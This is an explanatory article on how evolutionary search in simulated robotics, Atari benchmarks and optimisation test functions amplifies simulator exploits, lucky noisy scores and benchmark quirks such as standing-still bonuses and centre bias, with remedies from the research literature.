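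Tournaments then spread it quickly. A candidate with the highest score wins every tournament it enters, so a tournament of k candidates produces a parent without the exploit only if none of the k has it. If a share x of the population has the exploit now, and copying is perfect, the expected share in the next generation is

1 − (1 − x)ᵏ

While the exploit is rare, its share of the population grows by a factor of about k each generation. With k = 2, one exploiter in 1,000 grows to about 3 per cent of the population after five generations, 64 per cent after ten and more than 99.9 per cent after thirteen.

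David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb analysed this "takeover time" in 1991. For a population of n, their approximation is

(ln n + ln ln n) / ln k

generations, or 12.8 in this example. Larger tournaments are faster. McAndrews used a population of 20, with tournaments of three. With perfect copying, one top scorer would grow to about 3 copies, then 7, then 15, and fill the population in the fourth generation. The actual search had a brake on this, since it divided each candidate's fitness by the number of similar candidates.

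Mutation and recombination also slow the takeover. If they break the exploit in half of the children, a rare exploit's share of the population stays constant under two-way tournaments, because selection doubles it and breakage halves it. Three-way tournaments triple it before breakage, so it still grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation. An exploit therefore spreads fastest when it survives small changes to the policy.

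Lucky scores spread less easily than exploits. A lucky parent may have many children, but each child gets its own run and its own noise. If mutation does no harm, the children of the candidate that scored 4.6 should average 2.3. A lucky score does lasting damage when the algorithm stores it without rechecking it. Such and colleagues guarded against this by running each of the top ten candidates in every generation for 30 extra episodes and keeping the one with the best average as the elite.

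### Archives full of lucky solutions

MAP-Elites is especially exposed to this problem because its standard form scores each candidate once and keeps that score for as long as the candidate holds its cell. If a thousand near-identical policies have competed for one cell, the stored score will be about 3.24 standard deviations of noise above their true average. A new policy whose true average is one of those standard deviations higher then has only about a 1 in 80 chance of replacing the occupant. An even luckier policy can also replace it, which raises the score that later policies must beat.

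In 2022 and 2023, researchers re-ran archived policies to measure how much luck had distorted the results. Flageat and Cully tested MAP-Elites and several alternatives on four simulated tasks: an arm that reaches for different points, a six-legged robot, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". In the arm and six-legged tasks, they added random errors to the measured fitness and behaviour. In the other two, they varied the robot's starting position and speed. They then compared the *illusory archive*, which held the scores the algorithm had recorded, with a *corrected archive*. To build the corrected archive, they ran every policy 512 more times, took its median fitness and behaviour, and placed it in the cell that matched its median behaviour.

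MAP-Elites lost a larger share of its total score in this correction than any of the alternatives designed for uncertain tasks. On the walker, its corrected archive was even worse than that of a baseline that generated every new policy at random. Both methods kept the highest scorer in each cell, so the difference came from how they generated new policies. MAP-Elites made varied copies of the policies it had kept, and Flageat and Cully explain that it ended up testing similar policies repeatedly until one got a lucky score.

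Noise can also put policies in the wrong cells. If a sensor error makes a four-legged robot seem to walk on three legs, its policy may take the cell meant for three-legged walking. It may then keep that cell because no policy that really walks on three legs is fast enough to replace it. Erratic policies have more chances to be misplaced, because repeated evaluations of similar erratic policies land in many different cells.

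In *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022) also found losses when they re-ran archived policies 50 times on four simulated walking and running tasks. Every algorithm they tested lost some of its score, but one that made half its new policies with policy gradients lost less than ordinary MAP-Elites.

### The cost of testing again

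The simplest remedy, fixed re-sampling, runs every new candidate a set number of times before it can enter the archive. With 1,024 runs per generation and 32 runs per candidate, the algorithm can try only 32 new policies instead of 1,024. Flageat and Cully found that with the smallest budget they tested, 256 runs per generation, fixed re-sampling did worse than plain MAP-Elites. They suspect it also rejects too many candidates. An early policy that walks well only some of the time may be a useful step towards one that walks reliably, but its average score is too low for the archive.

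Averaging a small number of repeats can even make selection worse. In *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains*, Flageat, Grillotti and Cully (2023) tested noise that was usually mild but occasionally cut the score sharply. Plain MAP-Elites beat a version that averaged 30 runs. A likely reason is that most single scores included no large penalty and so were comparable, whereas each average depended on how many penalties happened to occur in that policy's runs.

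Archive re-sampling concentrates repeat runs on policies that have already done well. Each generation, the algorithm empties the archive, runs every policy once more, updates that policy's average and puts it back where it now belongs. It also keeps a few reserve policies in each cell in case the main one moves. In Flageat and Cully's tests, this method and a close variant were clearly the best on the ant, the hardest task. But the method needs enough runs to retest the whole archive every generation, and a new policy can still displace a well-tested one after a single lucky run. The variant addresses this second problem by giving each new policy as many runs as the typical archived policy has had, which takes longer.

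*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARIA, which repairs an archive after the search has finished. ARIA uses an evolution strategy to adjust each policy's parameters, first to make its behaviour land reliably in one cell and then to raise its fitness. It then works outwards, filling empty neighbouring cells. This increased the number of filled cells in the corrected archives by at least 50 per cent on all three tasks. The table gives the median total fitness of the corrected archives, with each policy's fitness rescaled to between 0 and 1.

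| Method | Arm | Ant | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 506 | 118 | 67 |
| Fixed re-sampling, 32 runs | 534 | 307 | 169 |
| ARIA, starting from a MAP-Elites archive | 722 | 766 | 81 |
| ARIA, starting from one evolved policy | 587 | 581 | 248 |

ARIA's result depends heavily on the archive it starts with. On the walker, the MAP-Elites archive was such a poor starting point that ARIA finished behind fixed re-sampling. ARIA also needs a lot of computation. Runs used up to 430 million evaluations and took from 20 minutes for the arm to 18.5 hours for the walker on one graphics processor. Grillotti and colleagues gave the other methods in the table the same maximum number of evaluations, so running those methods for as long as ARIA would not have closed the gap.

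*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) proposes Extract-ME, which needs fewer evaluations than archive re-sampling. It reserves a quarter of each generation's evaluations for retesting policies already in the archive. It picks these policies at random, favouring those ranked highest in their cells, and combines the new results with the old. With 1,024 evaluations per generation, Extract-ME matched the best existing method on every task and beat all of them on the ant. Archive re-sampling could not run on the ant or the six-legged robot because retesting the whole archive would have exceeded the budget.

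### Ageing evolution

Discarding candidates by age also stops a lucky score from persisting. Esteban Real and colleagues used this method, called ageing evolution, in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2019) to design neural networks that recognise images. They measured fitness as a network's accuracy after training, which varies because training is partly random.

The algorithm kept a population of 100 network designs. At each step it drew 25 at random, chose the most accurate, made a mutated copy, trained the copy from scratch and added it to the population. It then removed the oldest design, regardless of its score. A design could last only through its descendants, each of which was scored after its own training run. One lucky run could therefore give a design extra children, but could not keep it in the population.

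Ageing needs no repeat evaluations, but it also removes truly excellent candidates, and the population loses their qualities if no descendant inherits them. Deep-Grid, a variant of MAP-Elites from 2020, makes a similar trade-off. It stores many policies in each cell and lets a new policy replace any of them, including the highest scorer. Flageat and Cully found it the best overall choice on three of their four tasks, but it had difficulty with the ant task and was slow to settle on the best policies.

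Ageing is no better than re-sampling at removing exploits. A walker's lucky gain of 2.3 is not inherited, so its child has an expected gain of zero. But when a walker gains 10 from a simulator bug, its child inherits the behaviour, runs in the same simulator and gains 10 again unless mutation has broken the exploit.

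## Why evolution finds narrow, fixed behaviours

Variation has to produce an exploit before selection can keep it. Three features of evolutionary search affect which behaviours appear and survive: it scores whole episodes (complete runs of the task), can use sudden jumps in the score, and usually runs each policy without adding random noise to its actions.

### One score per episode

*Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, 2011) illustrates policy search with a grid of 25 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner, moves only right or down, and collects the points on each square until it leaves the grid. A policy lists one action for each square. The best route earns 17 points and crosses nine squares. Either move from the last square leaves the grid, so only eight of the policy's 25 actions affect its score. Because the grid never changes,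 one trial measures fitness exactly, and repeating it would not test the other actions. Selection for that score does not make those actions sensible, so an agent that starts on another square may move badly.

Q-learning, the reinforcement learning method that Moriarty and colleagues use for comparison, estimates a value for each of the 50 combinations of square and action. It therefore also learns about squares off the best route, if it explores them.

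A total score also doesn't measure how the agent earned it. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved networks with about 1.7 million parameters to play eight Atari games. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and loses a life by falling off. One evolved agent waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life, and the agent repeated the trick instead of finishing the level.

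This loop also depended on when the experimenters ended an episode. Some reinforcement learning researchers end a training episode when the agent loses a life, so the agent gets no credit for anything that follows. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue after a lost life to allow strategies that span several lives.

In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) evolved players for 61 games and found endless scoring loops in three of them. In Elevator Action, for example, the player repeated a series of timed jumps and ducks that dodged bullets and defeated enemies. The scores stayed finite only because every game stopped after 50,000 frames, or about 13 minutes.

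### Jumps in the score

Bugs often take effect only past a threshold. Suppose a walker covers 8 metres when one of its parameters, θ, is below 0.6, and 11 metres when θ is above 0.6, because its foot then hits the ground hard enough to trigger a collision error. Fitness is flat on both sides of the threshold, so a method that followed the slope would not move. A genetic algorithm can find the bug if a single child lands above 0.6. With a parent at 0.5 and a mutation standard deviation of 0.1, about 16 per cent of children land above 0.6.

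An evolution strategy averages over its cloud of variants, which turns the jump into a gradual climb:

J(θ) = 8 + 3 · Φ((θ − 0.6)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ at 0.1, the average is 8.5 metres when the centre is at 0.5 and 9.5 metres when it reaches 0.6, so the strategy moves towards the bug. With σ at 0.01, the threshold is ten standard deviations away from 0.5, and the cloud will in practice never touch it.

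Reinforcement learning can cross such thresholds too. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) point out in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that policy gradient methods and parameter search can use the same information: the states, actions and rewards from trial runs. Neither needs the simulator's gradient. A policy gradient method differentiates only the policy's action probabilities, and a random action can trigger a bug just as a random parameter can. Not needing the simulator's gradient therefore distinguishes evolution from methods that differentiate through the simulator, but not from ordinary reinforcement learning.

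Chrabaszcz and colleagues found an example of a jump, again in Q*bert. They used a basic evolution strategy from the 1970s, which scored 798 variants in each generation and moved to a weighted average of the best 50. In one run, the agent completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons unknown to the researchers, the game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms started to blink and the agent rapidly collected close to a million points before the time limit.

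They then tested the same network in 30 games, each beginning with a random wait of up to 30 steps. The score was low in 22 of them, so the mean of 263,242 and standard deviation of 433,050 do not describe a typical game. Two other runs of the same algorithm averaged 16,673 and 5,137, so not every run found the bug. The network that found it needed favourable starting conditions to trigger it again.

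An evolution strategy favours policies that tolerate changes to their parameters, but that tolerance did not protect these policies from changes in the game. On some games, even Chrabaszcz and colleagues' best policies scored very differently depending on the starting conditions.

### Memorised sequences

According to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, an agent can exploit bugs in Q*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for running Atari games as benchmarks, was originally well suited to such sequences because it was deterministic. Every game began in the same state, and each later state followed from the one before:

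sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state of the game at step t, aₜ is the player's action, and g stands for the game's rules. With a fixed starting state, a list of actions determines everything that happens, including the final score. An agent can therefore repeat a memorised list and earn the same score every time without reacting to anything on the screen.

Human players could not count on a game unfolding the same way each time. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that programmers commonly used a random number generator that advanced once per frame, even during the title screen. People take an unpredictable time to start playing, so the random numbers varied between games. A computer agent can start on exactly the same frame every time.

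Evolved policies can take advantage of this because most of them simply choose the action with the highest output. Suppose instead that each action has a probability ε of being random. The probability of completing n chosen actions without interference is then

(1 − ε)ⁿ

When ε, the chance that a random action replaces the chosen one, is 0.5 per cent, a sequence of 100 actions finishes without a random action 61 per cent of the time, and a sequence of 1,000 actions does so 0.7 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent, a rate that some reinforcement learning researchers have used on Atari, the figure for 100 actions falls to 0.6 per cent. Not every random action ruins a game, but a behaviour that needs exact timing will score little on average under such noise, whereas without noise it gets its full score in every generation.

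To measure how far memorisation could go, Hausknecht and colleagues replaced the game screen with random patterns generated from a fixed seed, so every game showed the same sequence. The patterns contained no information about the game, but a network could use them to track time. The researchers evolved populations of 100 networks for 150 generations, scoring each network on a single game. The resulting networks played about as well as the reinforcement learning agents available for comparison, and far better than random play.

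Networks evolved with NEAT, an algorithm that changes a network's wiring as well as its connection strengths, still scored significantly higher when they received the positions of objects on the screen. Memorising a sequence worked on these benchmarks, but it was usually not the best strategy.

Programs can also memorise action sequences without evolution. Machado and colleagues describe the Brute, a search program that replays the best sequence it has found and occasionally tries a random change. In the game Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known reinforcement learning agent. The researchers then made the software repeat the previous action with a probability of 25 per cent at each step. The Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Hausknecht and Stone found that the scores of evolved memorising networks also dropped sharply when only 0.5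 per cent of actions were random.

A random wait at the start is a weaker safeguard, because the rest of the game remains deterministic. In the Q*bert results that Chrabaszcz and colleagues published, nine of 12 entries each have the same score in all 30 test games, despite the waits. It is unclear from the test whether those policies reacted to the screen or merely repeated a sequence.

### Programs that ignore the screen

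In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (2018), Wilson, Luga and colleagues evolved programs short enough to read. Each program received the red, green and blue pixels of the screen and computed a value for every available action. The software then carried out the action with the highest value. In every generation, the algorithm made nine mutated copies of one parent and replaced the parent if a copy scored at least as well.

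In Centipede, where the player shoots at descending insects, one program from early in the search used no pixels. Only one of its outputs was active, so it pressed down, left and fire on every frame. This moved the player to the bottom left corner, which is safe from most enemies, and kept it shooting there. Programs from later in the search did use the screen to dodge, but most went back to the corner afterwards. They averaged 24,708 points over five runs. A professional human tester had scored 11,963, and none of the deep reinforcement learning agents in the comparison reached 5,000.

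The program for Kung-Fu Master mostly threw punches from a crouch, with some sideways movement. It usually chose the punch based on the average value of one colour across the screen. It averaged 57,400 points, against 22,736 for the human tester and 40,835 for the best reinforcement learning agent. One of the researchers tried crouching and punching by hand, scored higher than when playing normally, and adopted the tactic.

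Wilson and colleagues attribute the simplicity of these programs to scoring by episode. Selection favours whichever action scores highest on average over the whole game, so a simple policy that has found a good average beats a complicated one that is still learning when to use other actions. Mutation can easily produce the simple policy, because a change in one part of a program or network can make it choose the same action on every frame. This can be useful in Freeway, where a chicken earns points only by crossing a busy road and random actions rarely get it across. Hausknecht and colleagues found that evolution soon produced networks that only pressed "up", which later generations refined to avoid cars.

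Evolved programs can also react to what is happening in the game. In Boxing, Wilson and colleagues' program followed its opponent and trapped it against the ropes. Doing well in Boxing requires tracking the opponent, whereas a stationary player could score highly in Centipede.

The Centipede program was not relying on a memorised sequence either. The software in these experiments randomly repeated the previous action with a probability of 25 per cent, which would disrupt precise timing but makes no difference to a program that always takes the same action. Hausknecht and Stone acknowledge this limitation in their own version of the test. Whether the safe corner is a benchmark quirk depends on the task. If the task is to score well in Centipede, the corner is part of the game, and the program has found a strategy that would also work for human players. If the game is meant to test whether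 a program can learn to act on what it sees, the corner is a quirk, because a program can pass the test there without learning to do that.

### Parking in Centipede and Breakout

Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative differences between evolutionary strategies and reinforcement learning methods*, compared OpenAI-ES, the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. They chose these algorithms because the two are unusually similar, in that both estimate a gradient and follow it with the same optimiser. But OpenAI-ES runs a deterministic or nearly deterministic policy, while PPO samples its actions from a distribution that starts wide and usually narrows during training.

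They trained each algorithm ten times on each of 21 Atari games. PPO did significantly better on eight games and OpenAI-ES on six, with no significant difference on the other seven. These are some of the average scores:

| Game | OpenAI-ES | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 26,047 | 4,182 |
| Gravitar | 2,300 | 727 |
| Space Invaders | 1,218 | 608 |
| Breakout | 30 | 350 |
| Q*bert | 3,183 | 5,488 |
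| Beam Rider | 1,320 | 3,679 |

Milano and Nolfi mapped where the player spent its time in Centipede and Breakout. In both games, the OpenAI-ES player moved to one spot and stayed there for most of the game, while the PPO player moved around. Staying in one spot is a winning strategy in Centipede, where it resembles the corner strategy of Wilson and colleagues' programs. In Breakout, the player must keep a ball in the air with a paddle, so this strategy loses because a stationary paddle catches only some of the balls. It also blocks further progress there, since small changes to the policy tend to make it worse before they make it better.

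Milano and Nolfi report the same pattern, in general terms, for most of the other games with a clear winner. OpenAI-ES won some of these games with simple strategies that PPO did not discover, while PPO won others with more elaborate strategies. Venture was an exception, which they attribute to the long delay between actions and rewards. They publish position maps only for Centipede and Breakout, so the evidence for actual parking comes from those two games.

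Their explanation is that PPO cannot use a strategy that depends on staying in a precise position, because its random actions keep moving the player. That is probably too strong, since PPO's randomness usually decreases during training, and a policy that is almost certain of its actions could stay put. But by then it has spent its early training learning to cope with being out of position. An evolution strategy can also learn to do more in Breakout than park the paddle. In one of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' runs, the agent learned to make a hole in one side of the wall and send the ball through it, as the best reinforcement learning agents do, although the same network quickly lost from some starting conditions.

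Differences in how rewards are scored can also look like differences between algorithms. Reinforcement learning researchers often reduce every reward to −1, 0 or 1, so a large reward counts no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues left the rewards unchanged, and their best Space Invaders agent hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared.

Milano and Nolfi also tried adding action noise to OpenAI-ES on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D and a Humanoid. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 significantly improved the results on Hopper and Humanoid and made no significant difference on Walker2D. A standard deviation close to 1, which PPO starts with, worsened the results on all three. A small amount of action noise can therefore discourage solutions that need perfect precision without stopping evolution from working. Milano and Nolfi did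 not repeat the experiment on Centipede or Breakout, where it would have tested the explanation for parking more directly.

### Standing still for a bonus

Many simulated walking tasks give a bonus for every time step the robot stays upright. Suppose a walker earns one point per metre and one point per time step upright. Standing still for 1,000 time steps earns 1,000 points, while a clumsy first attempt at walking that covers 5 metres and falls after 60 time steps earns 65. Without the bonus, the two policies earn 0 and 5, and selection favours the one that moves.

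Milano and Nolfi trained Hopper and Walker2D with and without such a bonus, and compared OpenAI-ES with three reinforcement learning methods: PPO, TD3 and SAC. They judged all four methods by how far the robots travelled.

| Algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES | Walks | Stands still |
| PPO | Falls after a few steps | Improves |
| TD3 | Fails on Walker2D and in some Hopper runs | Improves |
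| SAC | Walks in most runs | Similar average, with less variation between runs |

On a third task, in which a two-legged walker crosses a course with obstacles, every algorithm learned to walk without the bonus and travelled less far when it was added.

The bonus is a benchmark quirk that Mania and colleagues encountered with a simple parameter search closely related to OpenAI-ES. Their Humanoid earned 5 points per step, so it could score almost 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps. Earlier researchers had set the threshold for success at 2,500 or 5,280, and a motionless robot easily passes the lower one. Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training and raised the threshold to 6,000. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) describes the same behaviour in the Humanoid and the same remedy.

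Mania and colleagues suspect that the designers added the bonus to help policies with random actions. Such a policy cannot easily keep the robot still, because its random actions keep pushing it about, so it has to learn to balance before it can walk. Milano and Nolfi offer a similar explanation for PPO's results. But random actions do not explain all the results in the table, since TD3 learns a deterministic policy and still needed the bonus, while SAC uses random actions and mostly managed without it. Milano and Nolfi conclude that the methods also differ in how well they explore.

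Reinforcement learning also produces policies that stand still if the bonus is large enough. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained Walker2D with TD3 and bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step. The robot walked best with a bonus of 1. With no bonus, finding a basic gait was too difficult, and with a bonus of 5, the robot balanced without ever stepping forward. The same term in the score can help one algorithm learn and hinder another, so the results of a comparison that uses only one scoring formula may depend more on the formula than on the algorithms.

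### Why fixed conditions are tempting

Varying the starting conditions is one way to discourage narrow behaviours, but it makes fitness noisy. Milano and Nolfi showed this in Slime Volley, a game in which two players try to land a ball on each other's side of a net. They trained one player against a fixed opponent and launched the ball at random angles and speeds. An untrained player rarely reaches the ball, so its early scores depended mainly on how often the ball came to its side. PPO learned the game quickly, but OpenAI-ES failed to learn it.

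They then balanced the launches by starting the ball in every second episode at the same speed as in the previous one but in the opposite direction. This kept the full range of launches but gave both players the same number of balls. OpenAI-ES now learned to play, which suggests that its original difficulty came from luck in the scores and not from the variety of situations.

PPO copes better because it compares each reward with the reward that it expected in that situation. If it expects to lose a point after a difficult launch, losing the point counts for little, and winning it counts for a lot. An evolution strategy works with the total and has no such correction. Milano and Nolfi gave it a partial one. OpenAI-ES tests its variants in pairs, θ + σε and θ − σε, and they made both members of a pair face the same launches. If the launches add roughly the same amount c to both scores, it cancels:

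(R₊ + c) − (R₋ + c) = R₊ − R₋

where R₊ and R₋ are the scores that the two variants would get under average launches. This version did significantly better than the standard one, even when the launches were already balanced.

Averaging repeated runs is the more common remedy, but Milano and Nolfi advise keeping the number of episodes small to save computation, and in most of their own experiments they scored each candidate on a single episode. An experimenter with limited computing time can avoid both the noise and the extra runs by starting every episode in the same way. A single run then measures fitness exactly, and progress is easier to see.

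But fixed conditions also preserve every quirk. If the ball in Slime Volley always came over the net at the same angle, a player could earn points by repeating one stroke, and that stroke would keep working in every generation. Milano and Nolfi regard variation as necessary for robust policies, even though their evolution strategy handled it worse than PPO did.

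## What recombination does to shortcuts

The Centipede program that pressed the same three buttons on every frame came from mutated copies of a single parent, so evolution can find narrow behaviours without recombination. But many genetic algorithms do recombine, and mixing two parents makes some shortcuts easier to reach and others harder to keep. The best-documented effects concern test functions, which are formulas researchers use to compare search algorithms. In these cases the algorithm benefits from a quirk, and people do the selecting when they adopt whichever algorithm scores best.

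### Variables that can be solved one at a time

A function is separable if the best value of each variable doesn't depend on the values of the others. Minimising such a function of n variables therefore reduces to n one-variable problems, as *Experimental Comparisons of Derivative Free Optimization Algorithms* (2010) explains.

Take the function

f(x, y) = x² + 100y²

which is a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at (0, 0). One parent is at (0, 1) and scores 100, and the other is at (1, 0) and scores 1. Lower is better here. Each parent has one coordinate right, so a child that takes x from the first and y from the second lands exactly on the optimum. Under uniform crossover, a quarter of the children do.

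Now turn the valley by 45 degrees, and turn the parents with it. In the new coordinates, u and v, the function is

g(u, v) = 50.5u² + 50.5v² + 99uv

and the parents are at about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). They still score 100 and 1, because each is at the same place in the valley as before. But they now have the same first coordinate, so swapping coordinates can only reproduce the parents. The parents have to turn too for this to happen. If they stayed at (0, 1) and (1, 0), swapping would still give (0, 0), which is the lowest point of both valleys.

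Mutations that change one coordinate at a time also become less useful. In the original valley, the better parent could reach the optimum by changing x alone. In the turned valley, changing one coordinate improves that parent's score from 1 to 0.99 at best.

Salomon (1996), in *Re-evaluating genetic algorithm performance under coordinate rotation of benchmark functions*, showed that most of the widely used test functions had independent variables, and that the usual design and settings of genetic algorithms were optimal for exactly that case. On these functions, the work many genetic algorithms need grows like n ln n, where n is the number of variables. After a rotation, it can grow as fast as nⁿ. For ten variables, n ln n is about 23 and nⁿ is ten billion, although these are growth rates and not running times. Salomon found this severe loss of performance in algorithms with a small mutation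 rate, so the result is not evidence against recombination alone.

The effect of recombination is clearer in differential evolution, which makes a mutant by adding the difference between two candidates to a third, then mixes the mutant's coordinates with those of an existing candidate. The crossover rate is the probability that a coordinate comes from the mutant, so at a rate of 1 the child is the unmixed mutant. *Is differential evolution rotationally invariant?* repeats a common recommendation to use a rate of 1 on rotated functions. Some versions adjust the rate themselves by remembering which values produced successful children. According to *A Longitudinal Analysis of the CEC Single-Objective Competitions (2010-2024)* (2026), rotated functions push the remembered rates towards 1, so these versions largely stop recombining.

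The same analysis links the decline of genetic algorithms after 2014 in a long-running optimisation competition to the introduction of heavily rotated functions. This is a correlation, and competing algorithms also changed over those years. In *Robustness and Invariance of Hybrid Metaheuristics under Objective Function Transformations* (2025), rotation changed the ranking of algorithms less than the other transformations did, though it significantly disrupted some methods.

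Kazadi points out that crossover and mutation normally work in whatever coordinates the problem uses. Switching to coordinates that split a function into a sum of smaller ones improved the search on 10 of 12 test functions.

Recombination is not always the best operator on separable problems. Sastry and Goldberg (2004), in *Let's Get Ready to Rumble*, compared crossover with a mutation operator that changes whole blocks of variables. In their analysis, mutation does better on separable problems with exact scores, and crossover does better when the scores contain random noise.

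Separability is a quirk only when the benchmark has it and the user's problem does not. Ambrosini (2026), in *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, optimised an office model with 22 variables for energy demand, overheating and daylight. Versions of differential evolution had the best median result on all three. A hybrid built on CMA-ES, which had come first on rotated test functions, finished eighth or ninth out of 11. Ambrosini suggests that the office problem is close to separable because a few variables, such as insulation and ventilation, matter far more than the rest. A walking controller is probably more like the turned valley, because the timing of the hip has to match that of the knee.

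### Optima in the middle of the range

Many classic test functions also have their optimum at zero in every variable, which is the centre of the search range. An operator that pulls candidates towards zero can solve such a function without using the scores. For example, if a coordinate starts between -100 and 100, halving it 40 times brings it within a ten-billionth of zero.

In *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, Kůdela (2023) tested 90 published methods for centre bias. He ran each method on 13 functions of 30 variables, with up to 50,000 evaluations per run and 20 runs per function, then shifted each function by 10 per cent of its range and ran the methods again. A shifted function is almost the same problem, so the ratio of the new error to the old should be near 1. Kůdela called a method centre-biased if the geometric mean of its 13 ratios was above 10, and 47 of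 the 90 methods were.

| Method | Year of publication | Mean ratio, shifted to unshifted error |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 1994 | 1.02 |
| Differential evolution | 1997 | 0.97 |
| Evolution strategy | 2002 | 1.14 |
| Grey wolf optimizer | 2014 | 889,000 |
| Harris hawks optimization | 2019 | 162,000 |
| Runge Kutta optimizer | 2021 | 73,600 |

On the Rastrigin function, which has many local dips, the Runge Kutta optimizer's average error rose from at most 0.00000001 to about 30 after the shift. One of the 13 functions served as a check because its optimum was already far from the centre. Each of the five methods Kůdela reports in detail did about equally well on that function with and without the shift.

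The standard genetic algorithm, differential evolution and evolution strategy all passed. The earliest method to fail dated from 2012, and most of the failures were much more recent. The same selection of exploits seems to happen among the methods themselves. A new method that drifts to the centre gets impressive results on the usual benchmark functions, which helps it get published and copied.

Ambrosini's experiments show how far this can mislead a user. Harris hawks optimization moves a swarm of candidates by rules named after the way hawks hunt. On eight classic functions, six of which had their optimum at the centre, it came first of 11 methods with 30 variables, though not with 10. When Ambrosini shifted and rotated seven of the functions, it came last with both 10 and 30 variables. On Rastrigin with 30 variables, its median result worsened from 10.5 to 339. It also had the worst median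 on all three objectives of the office problem.

Ambrosini applied the shift and the rotation together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the fall each caused. Kůdela applied only a shift, and this method's error still became 162,000 times larger, so centre bias probably explains most of the fall. To avoid such results, LaTorre, Molina and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in Bio-inspired Optimization Research*, advise against testing algorithms on functions that favour their biases, or only on separable functions.

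### Drift when the scores mean nothing

Algorithms can also favour parts of the search range without being designed to. *Structural bias in population-based algorithms* (Kononova, Corne and colleagues, 2018) tests for this "structural bias" by giving every candidate a random score unrelated to its position. Over many runs, an unbiased search should finish equally often in every part of the range.

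Their genetic algorithm recombined parents by blending them. For each of 30 variables, the child's value was

a + α(b − a)

where a and b are the parents' values and α is a random number between −0.25 and 1.25. With a population of five, the final positions in 50 runs were spread over almost the whole range. With a population of 100, they clustered around the centre.

Blending contracts a population towards its own average, apart from the spread that mutation puts back. For two unrelated parents, the variance of the child's value is E[α² + (1 − α)²], or 0.875, times the variance in the population. If the starting positions are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average of 100 of them typically lies about 0.03 from the middle, and the average of five about 0.13. A large population therefore contracts towards a point near the centre, while a small one may contract towards a point further away.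 Kononova and colleagues also prove, for a simplified version of the algorithm, that the spread tends to shrink whenever it is above a certain level, and that this level approaches zero as the population grows.

Uniform crossover doesn't cause this contraction, because it copies each value unchanged from one parent or the other. With blending, the pull is weak enough for a clear slope in the scores to overcome it. Kononova and colleagues saw no sign that it mattered on some standard test functions, but on one with its optimum at the edge of the range, larger populations failed to find the good solutions nearby. Kůdela's test could easily miss such a weak pull, because it looks for tenfold differences.

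Centre bias and structural bias come from search operators in general, not just recombination. Kononova and colleagues found that a particle swarm, which has no crossover, also finished in some places more often than others, with small swarms gathering in the corners. In *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance*, van Stein, Thomson and Kononova (2024) tested 435,456 configurations of CMA-ES on random scores, and a neural network classified 82 per cent of the configurations as centre-biased. The main influences included adapting the shape of the cloud of candidates, elitism, and the rule for handling candidates that fall outside the range. Changing the weights with which CMA-ES averages its best candidates had a limited or mixed effect, although they never switched the averaging off. They suggest that the cloud's shape matters because an ellipse fits badly into the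 corners of a box.

### Hitchhiking

Recombination is supposed to assemble good parts from different parents. In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* (1992), Mitchell, Forrest and Holland began designing test problems to find out when it does. The simplest uses a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earns 8 points if all its bits are 1 and nothing otherwise. If one parent has completed the first block and another the second, a single crossover can give a child both.

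The genetic algorithm nevertheless did badly. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest report in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* that it needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the perfect string. A hill climber that flipped one random bit at a time, and kept the change unless the score fell, needed 6,179.

In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest attribute the slow search at least partly to hitchhiking. Suppose one string completes the third block before any other string has completed a block. Its many descendants inherit the 0s in its second and fourth blocks along with the 1s in its third. These 0s spread through the population, even though they have to become 1s before the string can score higher.

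The experiments used single-point crossover, which cuts both parents at the same place and joins the front of one to the back of the other. Only one of the 63 possible cuts separates two neighbouring bits, whereas 32 of them separate two bits that are 32 places apart. The hitchhikers closest to a good block are therefore the hardest to remove.

Recombination doesn't cause hitchhiking, which also occurs in populations that only copy and mutate. In those populations, offspring inherit a successful parent's bad parts along with its good ones, and only mutation can remove the bad parts. Recombination can also replace them with better parts from another parent, but this stops working once selection has filled the population with descendants of one candidate, because both parents then have the same bad parts. Mitchell and colleagues calculated that, without this obstacle, recombination could solve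 the 64-bit problem in only about 700 evaluations. Their figure is for an idealised algorithm that can identify good blocks and joins them as soon as it finds them.

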